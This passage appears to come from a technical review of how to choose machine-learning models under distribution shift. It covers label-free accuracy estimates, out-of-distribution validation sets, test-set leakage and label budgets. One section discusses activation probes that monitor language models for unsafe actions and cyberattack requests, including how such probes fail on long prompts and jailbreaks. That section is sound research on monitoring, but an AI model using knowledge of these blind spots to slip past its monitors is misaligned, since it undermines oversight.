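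No method for estimating accuracy from unlabelled data can work in every case. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without assumptions about the classifier, its target accuracy can be determined only if the training distribution and the unlabelled target inputs together determine the correct target labels, which they generally do not. For example, the same zoo photographs are compatible with the background still matching the bird and with it no longer doing so, and a model that relies on the background is accurate only in the first case. Every method therefore makes an assumption about the shift, even if it is unstated.

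### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), assumes that a certain level of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in the same proportion before and after the shift. Confidence here is the highest probability that the model gives to any class. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on labelled ID validation data and note its confidence on each example and its overall error rate.
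2. Find the threshold *t* for which the share of validation examples with confidence below *t* equals the error rate.
3. Run the model on the unlabelled target data.
4. Take the share of target examples with confidence above *t* as the estimated accuracy.

Suppose a model gets eight of ten validation photographs right, so its error rate is 20%.

| Data | Confidence on ten photographs | Share above 0.75 |
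|---|---|---|
| ID validation | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 | 80% |
| Unlabelled target | 0.98, 0.96, 0.91, 0.88, 0.82, 0.77, 0.72, 0.66, 0.60, 0.52 | 60% |

A threshold of 0.75 leaves two validation photographs below it, matching the two validation errors. On the target data, six of ten photographs are above 0.75, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. The two misclassified validation photographs need not be the two with the lowest confidence, since only the counts have to match. Garg and colleagues also tried negative entropy, which uses the probabilities of all classes, and it usually worked slightly better than the highest probability.

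In their tests, ATC was typically two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. When it used negative entropy and confidence was first recalibrated on ID data, its estimates were off by an average of 0.8 points on new versions of ImageNet and 2.9 points on a new version of CIFAR-10. Errors were much larger when a class contained kinds of object missing from training, for example if a model had to recognise dog breeds it had never been trained on. Across four such datasets, the average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points.

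ATC's estimate can stay accurate under some changes in a spurious feature. Garg and colleagues proved that, for a classifier that uses one core feature and one spurious feature, the estimate is right however the spurious correlation changes. The proof assumes that the classifier gives the core feature positive weight and that the core feature's distribution within each class stays the same. When the two features conflict, they pull the output in opposite directions and confidence falls, so more conflicts in the target data put more examples below the threshold.

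A model that uses only the background has no such conflict. Suppose its confidence depends on how clearly the water or land shows, and this is as clear in the zoo photographs as in the training photographs. Then its confidence falls below the threshold for 5% of the photographs in each set, and ATC estimates its accuracy on the zoo photographs at 95% when the true figure is 50%. ATC correctly estimates 90% for the shape model. A developer who picks the model with the higher estimate therefore picks the background model, as they would using ID accuracy.

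### Agreement between models

Agreement between models can also be measured without labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured how often pairs of networks gave the same prediction, and plotted each pair's agreement on target data against its agreement on ID data, using the probit scale. Agreement followed a line when accuracy did, and not otherwise. When both did, the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

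A developer can use this to check whether ID accuracy is a sensible guide for a particular shift. The developer runs all candidates on ID validation data and on unlabelled target data, measures how often each pair of models agrees on each dataset, and fits a line to the two agreement rates across pairs. If the points are widely scattered around the line, ID accuracy probably should not decide which model to use. Baek and colleagues called a fit strong when R² was at least 0.95 and weak when it was at most 0.75.

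The fitted line can also be used to estimate OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. On CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A model with 95% ID accuracy has a probit value of 1.645, and 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 is about 1.20, which corresponds to an estimated OOD accuracy of 88.6%. The true accuracy line, which requires labels, gives 87.9%.

Baek and colleagues call this simple version ALine-S. It applies the same formula to every candidate, so as long as the line slopes upwards it ranks candidates exactly as ID accuracy does. A second version, ALine-D, can change the order because it also uses each model's own agreement with the others. For every pair *i* and *j*, it sets up the equation

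$$\frac{u_i + u_j}{2} = g^{\text{OOD}}_{ij} + a\left(\frac{v_i + v_j}{2} - g^{\text{ID}}_{ij}\right),$$

where *u* is a model's unknown OOD accuracy, *v* its ID accuracy, *g* the pair's agreement, all on the probit scale, and *a* the slope of the agreement line. With at least three models, a least-squares fit then gives an estimate for each.

The table compares ALine-D with ATC in Baek and colleagues' tests. The errors are average differences between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

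| Test data | R² of the agreement line | ALine-D error | ATC error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| FMoW satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| iWildCam | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

The two methods do about equally well where agreement follows a line. Both do worse on the last two datasets, but the low R² is a warning sign that ATC alone doesn't provide. The developer doesn't need a large pool of models either. Checkpoints from a single training run gave average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2. However, the slopes matched only for neural networks, and nobody has proved that they must match.

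The approach assumes that the candidates do not all make the same mistakes. If every candidate relies on the background, they agree as often at the zoo as on the validation data. The agreement line then predicts no loss of accuracy, even though every model's accuracy falls to 50%.

A mixed pool can also mislead. Suppose it contains three background models with 95% ID accuracy, which agree with each other on 97% of photographs everywhere, and one shape model with 90% ID accuracy. The shape model agrees with each background model on 86% of validation photographs and 50% of zoo photographs. ALine-D then estimates zoo accuracy at 91% for each background model and 68% for the shape model, but the true figures are 50% and 90%. The line still fits well, because the pairs form only two clusters and a line can always pass through two clusters. A larger pool with more varied models would probably scatter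 the points, which would suggest that the estimates are unreliable but would not reveal which group to trust.

### Accuracy on a second task

A third way to use unlabelled images is to give the network a second task whose answers are known without labelling. In *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021) trained networks to classify images and also to predict how far they had been rotated. The developer turns each target image by a known angle, so rotation accuracy can be measured on any set of images. Across a series of datasets, rotation accuracy had a correlation above 0.88 with classification accuracy, and a linear regression on it estimates classification accuracy for a new test set.

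The method also requires the network to learn the rotation task during training, so the developer can't apply it to a finished model from elsewhere. Someone must then fit the regression on test sets with known accuracy, and that fit may not carry over to another kind of shift. Garg and colleagues tested this kind of transfer with a different score, the fall in a model's average confidence. They fitted a regression on shifts with familiar kinds of object and applied it to unfamiliar kinds. The regression reduced the average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was 10.2 points without a regression.

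Using rotation prediction to judge a model assumes that the same changes in the data make both classification and rotation prediction harder. This is plausible for blur or bad lighting. It fails for the background model at the zoo, where water is still at the bottom of the picture and sky at the top. The network can still predict rotation accurately from the scene, even though the scene no longer indicates the type of bird.

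### Scores from the training data alone

Sometimes the developer has no target data, even unlabelled, but has training data from several sources, called domains, such as hospitals or nature parks. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the examples to which it gives 80% confidence. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021), by Wald, Feder and colleagues, treats calibration in each training domain as a sign that the model uses features whose link to the label is stable.

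Suppose the background matches the bird in 99% of photographs from one park and in 91% of those from another. A background model that is always 95% confident is right 95% of the time overall, but its confidence is 4 points too low in the first park and 4 points too high in the second. A shape model that is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time in each park is calibrated in both. The shape model has lower ID accuracy but better calibration. Among models that reach a minimum validation accuracy, Wald and colleagues select the one with the lowest average calibration error across the training domains.

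This requires the harmful feature to vary already between the training domains. If the background matches the bird 95% of the time in both parks, the background model is perfectly calibrated in both but wrong half the time at the zoo. The limit on invariant learning described earlier has the same cause.

The marginal likelihood does without a validation set altogether. It is the probability that a type of model gives to all the training labels, averaged over the parameter values it could have had before training. Its logarithm is a sum over the training examples in order:

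$$\log p(y_1, \ldots, y_n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p(y_k \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{k-1}),$$

where every term also takes the inputs into account. A type of model therefore scores well if it predicts each label accurately after seeing only the earlier ones. For neural networks, developers have to approximate this quantity.

The marginal likelihood is a good guide to OOD behaviour only if the model that learns fastest from the training data also keeps predicting well when the data change. Simplicity bias makes that doubtful. The negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood is the number of bits needed to encode the labels, much like the compressed length in Marty and colleagues' theory. If background and shape predict the label equally well and the background is simpler, the marginal likelihood will tend to favour the background model.

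### Estimating accuracy is not ranking candidates

Most of the evidence so far is about estimating accuracy rather than choosing a model. Suppose three candidates have true target accuracies of 80%, 82% and 84%. A method that estimates 83%, 82% and 81% has an average error of only 2 points but ranks the candidates in reverse order. A method that estimates 60%, 62% and 64% has an average error of 20 points but ranks them correctly. Estimating accuracy is the right approach for deciding whether any candidate is good enough to use, or when to raise an alarm after deployment, but only the differences between candidates matter for choosing among them.

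The experiments behind these methods often hold the model fixed and change the data. Garg and colleagues did this in their main tests of ATC, and Deng and colleagues also measured their correlation across test sets. Baek and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.995 between ALine-D's estimates and true accuracy, but that figure comes from one network on many kinds and degrees of image corruption. It is evidence that ALine-D can be used to rank test sets by difficulty for that network, but not that it can be used to pick the best of several networks on one test set.

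When Baek and colleagues compared many models on the same shift, ATC's estimates were least accurate for the models with low OOD accuracy. This is a serious weakness for model selection, because those are the models a developer most needs to reject.

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier methods for selecting models without target labels and concludes that they have proved unreliable, especially in realistic conditions. Several studies it cites found that the scores used to rank models had a weak or even negative correlation with target accuracy. Many of those scores are based on one model's predictions alone, for instance on how confident they are.

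Kay and colleagues' method mainly chooses which examples to label, but its starting point uses no labels. For each example, it adds up the candidates' predicted probabilities for each class and takes the class with the highest total as a provisional label. It then rates each candidate by how well it matches those labels. On 20 of 26 selection tasks in images and text, this did at least as well as the best existing label-free method. This approach assumes that the candidates' combined predictions are usually right. In the pool of three background models and one shape model, the provisional labels at the zoo would follow the background, so the shape model, the only good candidate, would come last.

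### Choosing a stage of a training run

The most recent test concerns the narrower choice among checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at intervals during training. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, asked whether calibration on the training domains can improve on the usual rule of picking the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy.

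Their procedure first keeps every checkpoint within 0.5 points of the best validation accuracy. It then computes two scores on the validation data: the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a checkpoint for giving the correct label a low probability, and a calibration error computed class by class. It rescales each score so that the best remaining checkpoint gets 0 and the worst gets 1. It then takes the higher of each checkpoint's two rescaled scores and picks the checkpoint for which that number is lowest. Between checkpoints scoring (0.2, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.4), it picks the second, because 0.5 is lower than 0.7.

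Liu and colleagues developed the rule on PACS, then applied it to 360 training runs on two other collections, everyday objects in different styles and camera-trap photographs. The predicted probabilities on the unseen domain improved slightly on average. Accuracy rose by 0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.50, so the gain could be zero. Across all 540 runs, including those on PACS, the rule chose a less accurate checkpoint than the usual method in 118, and in 76 of those it lost at least one point. A developer who needs trustworthy probabilities may find the rule worthwhile, but there is little reason to expect it to improve accuracy.

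The accuracy filter is essential. When Liu and colleagues removed it and chose by calibration error alone, they picked the untrained network in 94% of the runs on everyday objects, with an average accuracy of 2.6%. An untrained network has low confidence and is usually wrong, so its calibration error is small.

In a separate set of 180 runs on the same objects, averaging the weights of several checkpoints gave 62.6% accuracy on the unseen domain, compared with 61.0% for the new rule. If the candidates come from one run, averaging their weights may therefore be better than choosing one.

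Liu and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on the training domains can always find the most accurate checkpoint. The reason is much the same as why ID data can't show whether a bird detector or a sky detector is the better choice.

The 0.5-point limit also matters when models rely on different features. In the example of the two parks, calibration favoured the shape model, but its validation accuracy was 5 points below that of the background model, so Liu and colleagues' rule would have excluded it before anyone looked at its calibration.

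## Choosing data for an out-of-distribution validation set

With an out-of-distribution validation set, a developer can compare the candidate models directly and pick the most accurate one. Deciding which data to label is difficult, because a model that relies on a spurious feature still has an advantage on many data sets that differ from the training set.

### The shortcut has to fail in the validation data

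In the first bird example, the shape model is right 90% of the time wherever it is used, and the background model's accuracy is the share of images whose background agrees with the label. The table adds a third model, which predicts the opposite of what the background suggests.

| Validation photographs | Background agrees with label | Shape model | Background model | Reversed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
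| Another park, new camera | 95% | 90% | 95% | 5% |
| A park where many ducks rest on land | 70% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| A zoo | 50% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Photographs picked for misleading backgrounds | 5% | 90% | 5% | 95% |

The photographs from another park are OOD, but the background model does better on them because water birds there still appear on water. The shape model does better in the second park and at the zoo. It beats the background model whenever the background agrees with the label in fewer than 90% of the photographs. The validation set therefore has to weaken the correlation between background and label enough to change the ranking, but it doesn't have to match the zoo exactly.

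Reversing the correlation instead of removing it causes a different mistake. If we validate on the photographs with misleading backgrounds, we choose the reversed model, which is right only half the time at the zoo. Its ID accuracy of 5% would reveal the problem, which is one reason to check ID accuracy as well.

A second change in the data can also hide the first. Suppose the validation photographs were taken at dusk, when the background agrees with the label 80% of the time but the bird's shape is so hard to see that the shape model is right only 65% of the time. The shortcut is weaker than in training, but the background model is still 15 points more accurate. The background model is the wrong choice if the target photographs are taken in daylight.

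If a developer suspects a particular feature, they can count how often it agrees with the label in a proposed validation set before testing any model. Otherwise, they have to rely on collecting data from somewhere that resembles the target.

### Three strategies

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced the DomainBed test suite, described three ways to get validation data. All three assume that the training data come from several domains and that the model will be used in a new one.

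In pooled training-domain validation, the developer sets aside part of each training domain, merges these parts, and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the merged set. This is ordinary ID validation with several sources. It assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains.

Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation simulates the move to a new domain. For each training setting (a choice of learning rate, batch size and so on), the developer leaves out each training domain in turn, trains a model on the others, and measures its accuracy on the domain left out. The developer averages these accuracies, picks the setting with the highest average, and retrains with it on all the training domains. This method assumes that the new domain differs from the training domains in the same kind of way that they differ from each other.

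Oracle selection uses labelled data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited each algorithm to 20 evaluations on these data, one per hyperparameter setting, and evaluated only the final checkpoint of each run. They did not regard the result as a valid benchmark score.

With 20 settings and three training domains, pooled validation and oracle selection each require 20 trained models. Leave-one-domain-out requires 60, plus one for the final retraining. It also selects a setting rather than a finished model. If the candidates differ only in their random seeds, it can't choose between them, and the retrained model may rely on different features from the models that produced the high average.

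### What DomainBed found in 2020

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks, covering nine algorithms and seven image collections. The table gives accuracy on the unseen domain for standard training (ERM) and, in one row, for invariant risk minimisation (IRM). IRM looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every training domain. The second row is recalculated from the published averages.

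| Algorithm and data | Pooled validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, all seven collections | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| ERM, without Colored MNIST | 69.5% | 68.7% | 70.7% |
| ERM, Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 46.2% | 52.7% |
| ERM, Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| IRM, Colored MNIST | 51.8% | 36.3% | 70.2% |

Pooled validation beat leave-one-domain-out on average for all nine algorithms. For ERM, however, the difference falls from 3.2 points to 0.8 when Colored MNIST is excluded. Colored MNIST has only three domains, so with one held out for testing and another for validation, each trial model is trained on a single domain. Data from one domain can't show that the link between colour and label varies, which probably explains much of leave-one-domain-out's poor result there.

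Colored MNIST is also the collection most similar to the bird example. In two of its domains, a digit's colour usually agrees with the label, and in the third it usually matches the wrong label. When the third is the test domain, using colour improves accuracy on all the pooled validation data. Oracle selection raised IRM's accuracy by 18.4 points, so the search had produced much better models that pooled validation did not select.

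The selection strategy also changes which algorithm appears better. On Colored MNIST, IRM leads ERM by 11.7 points with oracle selection but trails it slightly with pooled validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that an algorithm for generalising to new domains is incomplete unless it comes with a method for choosing its settings.

On the camera-trap photographs of Terra Incognita, the oracle's advantage was 5.5 points. On several other collections it was below one point. On Office-Home, which contains images of everyday objects in different styles, the oracle did slightly worse than pooled validation, which can happen because the oracle had fewer checkpoints to choose from.

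### Later benchmarks

More recent comparisons have found similar or smaller gaps between ID validation and the oracle. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured gaps of 0.07 to 1.26 points on groups of domains from two large image collections, DomainNet and NICO++.

In *HAROOD*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) ran a similar comparison on data from wearable sensors. They trained 88,320 networks with 16 methods to recognise activities across changes of person, sensor position, data set and time. Oracle selection beat pooled validation by nearly 2 points, and the methods ranked largely the same under both. Their oracle takes the best score on the full test set rather than on a separate part of it, so some of the advantage may be luck.

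Pooled validation may still fail to guard against shortcuts, even though these averages are small. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in most of the DomainBed collections, a new domain changes how the images look but probably not which label belongs to which object. The gap is much larger on Colored MNIST, where the useful feature itself changes. A developer who expects a shortcut to fail should give that result more weight than the average over the seven collections.

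### Two unseen hospitals can favour different models

Data from a new place may be a poor substitute for data from the target. The tissue dataset Camelyon17 has data from separate hospitals for training, validation and testing, so a developer can choose a model using data from one unseen hospital and test it on data from another. Teney and colleagues compared the accuracy of their diversified classifiers at both. The models that did best at the validation hospital were usually not those that did best at the test hospital, and accuracy at neither hospital correlated with ID accuracy.

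| Training method | Best accuracy at validation hospital | Best accuracy at test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.9% | 68.4% |
| Independence loss | 85.3% | 74.6% |
| Full method with fine-tuning and merging | 88.4% | 82.5% |

Each column reports the best model for that hospital, so the two figures in a row can come from different models. The full method improved the best accuracy by 3.5 points at the validation hospital and by 14.1 points at the test hospital. The standard classifier already did fairly well at the validation hospital, which suggests that the features it relied on failed less there. A validation hospital like this gives only weak evidence against a model that will fail at the test hospital.

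Labelled images from the test hospital worked much better. In a few repeated runs, Teney and colleagues held out 1% of its images, fewer than 1,000, and the models' accuracy on those images had a correlation of 0.9987 with their accuracy at that hospital. For a developer who knows where a model will be used, labelling a few images from that site may be more useful than obtaining a large labelled set from another.

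### A validation site between training and target

Sometimes the target has no labels yet, but another site already shows part of the expected change. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) tested such a case in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*. They used records of 30,680 intensive-care patients in the United States to predict which would die in hospital. They trained models on data from three regions, validated them on hospitals with no recorded region, and tested them on the South.

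Zhang and colleagues then added an artificial shortcut, a copy of the correct outcome with some values flipped. In the strongest version, they flipped 0%, 10% and 20% of the values in the training regions, 50% at the validation site and 90% in the South, the test site. The feature was therefore highly predictive in training, useless at the validation site and usually wrong at the test site.

They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for one who survived. Random guessing gives 0.5.

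| Average flip rate in training | ERM chosen on training regions | ERM chosen at validation site |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.678 |
| 30% | 0.694 | 0.697 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.865 |

With the strongest shortcut, selecting models on data from the validation site yielded a moderately useful model instead of one worse than guessing. The other seven algorithms also improved, from a range of 0.317–0.400 to 0.612–0.733. All of these results remained well below the roughly 0.87 that ERM reached without the added feature. With weaker shortcuts, the choice of validation data made almost no difference.

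As in the bird example, the validation site did not have to match the target. Its flip rate of 50% was enough to penalise models that relied on the shortcut, even though the rate at the test site was 90%. Zhang and colleagues had designed the validation site with this intermediate rate and expected the improvement.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues added noise to patients' admission weight. The noise was correlated with the outcome in training, and the correlation was reversed in the South. In one of the strongest versions, choosing models at the validation site raised ERM's AUROC from 0.209 to 0.492, still no better than guessing. The search may have produced few or no models that ignored the altered weight, in which case better validation data could not help.

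On unmodified data, validating on an external site brought no such gain. For chest X-rays, Zhang and colleagues trained on two American collections, validated on a third and tested on one from outside the United States. ERM scored 0.862 when they selected models on the training collections and 0.845 when they selected on the third. That difference of 0.017 is larger than the standard deviation of either score (0.007 and 0.014), so the third collection may have been slightly worse for selecting models. For pneumonia alone, the scores were 0.718 and 0.697, a difference well within the variation between repeated runs. Neither result gives a reason to think that data from just any outside hospital is better for validation than ID data.

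### When a small OOD set does worse

Choosing a model using a narrow OOD set can even give worse results than using ID data. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) found this in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, a study of whether networks can recognise new combinations of familiar properties, such as a green apple after learning from yellow apples and green bananas.

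Camposampiero and colleagues picked a checkpoint from each training run using one of two main scores. The ID score was accuracy on a random 10% of the training data. The OOD score was accuracy on a single combination of properties left out of training. They then compared the chosen checkpoint with the oracle, the checkpoint with the best test accuracy in that run.

Across more than 3,600 models, the checkpoints chosen by ID accuracy fell an average of 9.26 points short of the oracle, and those chosen by OOD accuracy fell 9.97 points short. The 0.71-point difference is small compared with either shortfall. A weighted mix of the two scores did not beat ID accuracy. Because the choice was between stages of the same training run, the result is also limited evidence about how to choose between, say, a finished shape model and a finished background model.

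A likely explanation is that the OOD set contains only one combination, so every image in it has the same correct answer. If that combination is the green apple, a checkpoint that calls everything green an apple scores 100% on the OOD set while getting all the green bananas wrong. More images of green apples would make the score more precise but would not expose this mistake. Camposampiero and colleagues also observe that models with good OOD accuracy often underfit the training data, so choosing by OOD accuracy alone can select a checkpoint that hasn't learned the task properly.

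The same problem can occur in a set that looks varied. Suppose the OOD set for the bird classifiers contains only ducks on lawns. The background model gets none of them right and the shape model gets 90%, but a model that always answers "water bird" gets 100%. Adding land birds near water would remove that model's advantage.

*PRISM* (2026) used a validation set to choose which layer of a language model to probe for signs of unsafe actions. The probes were small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. Each language model produced 2,560 responses to 16 scenarios, but only two of Qwen's responses were unsafe, and both came from the same family of scenarios. Layers were selected by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsafe responses caught and the share of other responses passed. With only two unsafe responses, catching or missing one changes the score by 25 percentage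 points, so the choice of layer for Qwen depended heavily on one family of scenarios.

### Leakage from the test domain

An oracle score is no longer a fair estimate of a model's accuracy after a developer uses it to choose that model. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a developer tests them on the same 500 examples. If their errors are unrelated, the best score will be about 83% on average, by chance. A second set of examples, kept apart until the choice is final, would give an estimate of about 80%.

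Repeated use of a test set can also favour models that exploit how it was built. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) documents this for VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images. Its designers split the questions so that common answers in training would be uncommon in the test. For instance, if the answer to most questions beginning "Is there a" was "yes" in training, the answer to most such questions in the test might be "no".

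VQA-CP has no official validation set, and most researchers used the test set to choose their models. They also knew that the answer frequencies in the test set were roughly the reverse of those in the training set. To show how much this knowledge helps, Teney, Kafle and colleagues tested several simple methods, including random guessing weighted toward answers that were rare in training.

| Method | Yes/no questions, ID | Yes/no questions, OOD | Other questions, OOD |
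|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 79.5% | 43.0% | 44.0% |
| Reversed random guessing | 55.4% | 83.3% | 0.0% |
| Standard model, top answer forbidden | 44.1% | 82.4% | 22.3% |
| Random-image penalty, weight 5 | 70.7% | 75.1% | 46.0% |
| Random-image penalty, weight 12 | 64.2% | 83.9% | 44.2% |

"Other questions" are those whose answer is not yes, no or a number. Reversed guessing doesn't use the image, yet on yes/no questions it beat the best published result in the comparison, 72.8%. Like the reversed bird model, it does well only because the correlation is reversed in the test data.

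The last two rows show how this affects model selection. The random-image penalty discourages a model from giving the right answer when the question is paired with an unrelated image. A developer who picks the penalty weight with the highest overall test accuracy would choose 12, which scores 55.4%, over 5, which scores 51.2%. Most of that advantage comes from yes/no and number questions. On the other questions, which are much harder to guess, a weight of 12 is hardly better than the standard model. It also lowers ID accuracy more than a weight of 5 does.

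Teney, Kafle and colleagues explain that tuning to the test set is more harmful with an out-of-distribution (OOD) test than with an ordinary one. The best settings for an OOD test can differ greatly from those for the training distribution, so tuning to that particular test can raise the score more. They recommend also testing the same trained model on held-out training questions, and building benchmarks with several kinds and degrees of shift.

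Yu and colleagues found evidence for using several test domains. When a single setting had to serve three test domains instead of one, the oracle's advantage over ID validation shrank by 35% to 79%. A setting that happens to suit one domain is less likely to suit all three. As another safeguard, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest adding random noise to each accuracy before the developer sees it, so that very small differences can't guide the choice.

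Information can also leak in through pretraining. Yu and colleagues took networks pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs and retrained either the last layer or the whole network. On Office-Home, retraining only the last layer gave higher accuracy in the unseen domains (67.9%) than retraining the whole network (65.5%). On the sketches in PACS, it gave much lower accuracy (45.9% against 77.1%). The Office-Home result suggests that much of the accuracy came from ImageNet rather than from the training domains. A validation set of ordinary photographs may therefore resemble a network's pretraining data even if none of the photographs appear in the later training data. Such a set is a poor substitute for sketches when the model will be used on sketches.

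### Choosing probes for language models

Developers of activation probes face the same choice of validation data. They may train a probe on short prompts and then use it to monitor long conversations, or train it on one collection of prompts and use it on another. Two recent studies avoid leakage by choosing the layer without any shifted data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares all 32 layers by cross-validation on the training set. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) chooses the layer on in-distribution programming problems and then tests the probe on shifted ones.

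Selecting the layer by ID accuracy keeps the final OOD scores fair, but it makes the same assumption as pooled validation. If one layer encodes a shortcut that works well on the training prompts, and another encodes the intended property slightly less clearly, the first will have higher ID accuracy and be selected.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a larger case in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team knew that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, but training on long prompts would have raised the cost more than tenfold.

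Kramár and colleagues' validation set contained short attacks and short harmless prompts. Their test set added long prompts, conversations with several turns, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). They kept the two sets different to avoid tuning the probes' decision thresholds to the test distribution.

The short prompts were still useful for choosing between random seeds. Kramár and colleagues trained probes from many seeds and found they could pick ones that did better on both validation and test data. However, a validation set without long prompts can't directly show which probe design handles them best, so they based their design on why probes fail. A probe that averages over a long prompt can dilute a short harmful passage, so they designed one that takes the highest score at any point in the prompt. A separate set of long prompts, used only for validation,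 would test such designs directly without the cost of training on long prompts, as long as the final test used different ones.

The choice of held-out data can matter more than the choice of probe. *Latent Undertow* (2026) applied a leave-one-out test to 29 data sets, training probes for a user's intent on 28 and testing them on the remaining one. The best probe design had an average AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.998 on in-distribution data. The standard deviation of accuracy across the held-out sets was 25 to 30 points, compared with about one point in ordinary cross-validation. The differences between probe designs were small by comparison. A developer who had validated on only one of the 29 sets could easily have misjudged how well any of the probes would do on another.

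## How many labels are needed and which examples to label

The number of validation labels needed to choose among the candidate models depends on how far apart they are in accuracy and how often they disagree.

### Telling two models apart

Suppose one model is right on 85% of the target data and another on 80%. The developer wants a test with 5% significance (a 5% risk of finding a difference between equally accurate models) and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the real 5-point difference). Testing each model on its own random sample would take about 900 labelled examples per model.

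Testing both models on the same examples takes fewer. Give each example a score of 1 if only the better model is right, −1 if only the other model is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average score is δ, the difference in accuracy. If exactly one model is right on a share *d* of the examples, the scores have variance *d* − δ², and the number of examples needed is about

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

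The two *z* values from the normal distribution are 1.96 for 5% significance and 0.84 for 80% power, so the square of their sum is about 7.85. If the task has two classes and the models disagree on 20% of examples, *n* is 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.0025) / 0.0025, or about 620.

The models disagree on only about 124 of those 620 examples. The rest score 0 whatever their labels are, so labelling them adds nothing to the comparison. The developer can run both models on unlabelled data and label a random sample of the disagreements, which reduces the work to about 125 labels. The better model should be right on about 62.5% of them and the other on 37.5%. Multiplying that 25-point gap by the 20% disagreement rate gives the 5-point difference in accuracy. However, these labels don't measure how accurate either model is overall, because the results would look the same if the models were right 55% and 50%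 of the time.

The reduction in labels is this large because the task is binary. When two models disagree, one of them must be right, so every labelled disagreement shows which one. With more classes, both can be wrong. If the models disagree on 30% of examples and are both wrong on a third of those, the developer has to label about 186 disagreements to get the same 124 in which one model is right.

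The table applies the formula to other binary cases.

| Accuracies | Disagreement | Random labels | Labels if only disagreements are labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% and 80% | 20% | 620 | 124 |
| 85% and 80% | 10% | 306 | 31 |
| 81% and 80% | 10% | 7,800 | 780 |
| 90% and 50% (shape and background models at the zoo) | 50% | 17 | 8 |

The formula is only approximate for samples as small as those in the last row. In that case, an exact test has 89% power with only 12 labelled disagreements. Many labels are needed when the candidates are nearly equal, but choosing the wrong one then does little harm.

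Choosing a model also takes less evidence than proving that it is better. If the developer picks whichever model is right more often on 16 random disagreements and breaks ties by coin toss, they pick the 85% model over the 80% model about 84% of the time, and the shape model over the background model more than 99.9% of the time.

Teney and colleagues found a 99.87% correlation with test accuracy on Camelyon17 using fewer than 1,000 labelled images. With 1,000 labels, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, but all the candidates are tested on the same images, so much of that error is shared and doesn't change their order. Such a high correlation also depends on the candidates being far apart in accuracy, so it doesn't mean that 1,000 labels can separate the best two.

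### How DivDis picks examples

DivDis, which trains several output heads to give different answers on unlabelled target data, also uses disagreement to choose between them. Lee and colleagues rank each target example *x* by the total distance between the heads' predictions,

$$\sum_{i \neq j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|,$$

label the examples at the top of the list, and keep the head that gets the most of them right. By default they use two heads and 16 labels. On the joined digit and vehicle images, a single label was enough to find the better head.

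They also tried labelling random target examples. This needs more labels because the heads agree on many of the examples, but the developer can collect the labels before training any model.

Another experiment compared using labels to choose a model with using them to train one. On versions of Waterbirds and CelebA (celebrity portraits) in which the spurious feature always matched the training label, DivDis with 4 target labels had higher worst-group accuracy than two methods that trained on 128. One added the labelled examples to the training set, and the other used them to retrain the network's last layer. The comparison is not quite equal, since DivDis also trains on unlabelled target data.

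Labelling the most extreme disagreements is riskier than labelling random ones. The heads are most confident and most opposed on these examples, and the head that does better on them may not do better on the other disagreements. This matters little when one head uses the core feature and the other uses a shortcut that fails, but it could matter more when each head uses a mix of both features.

### Active selection from a large pool

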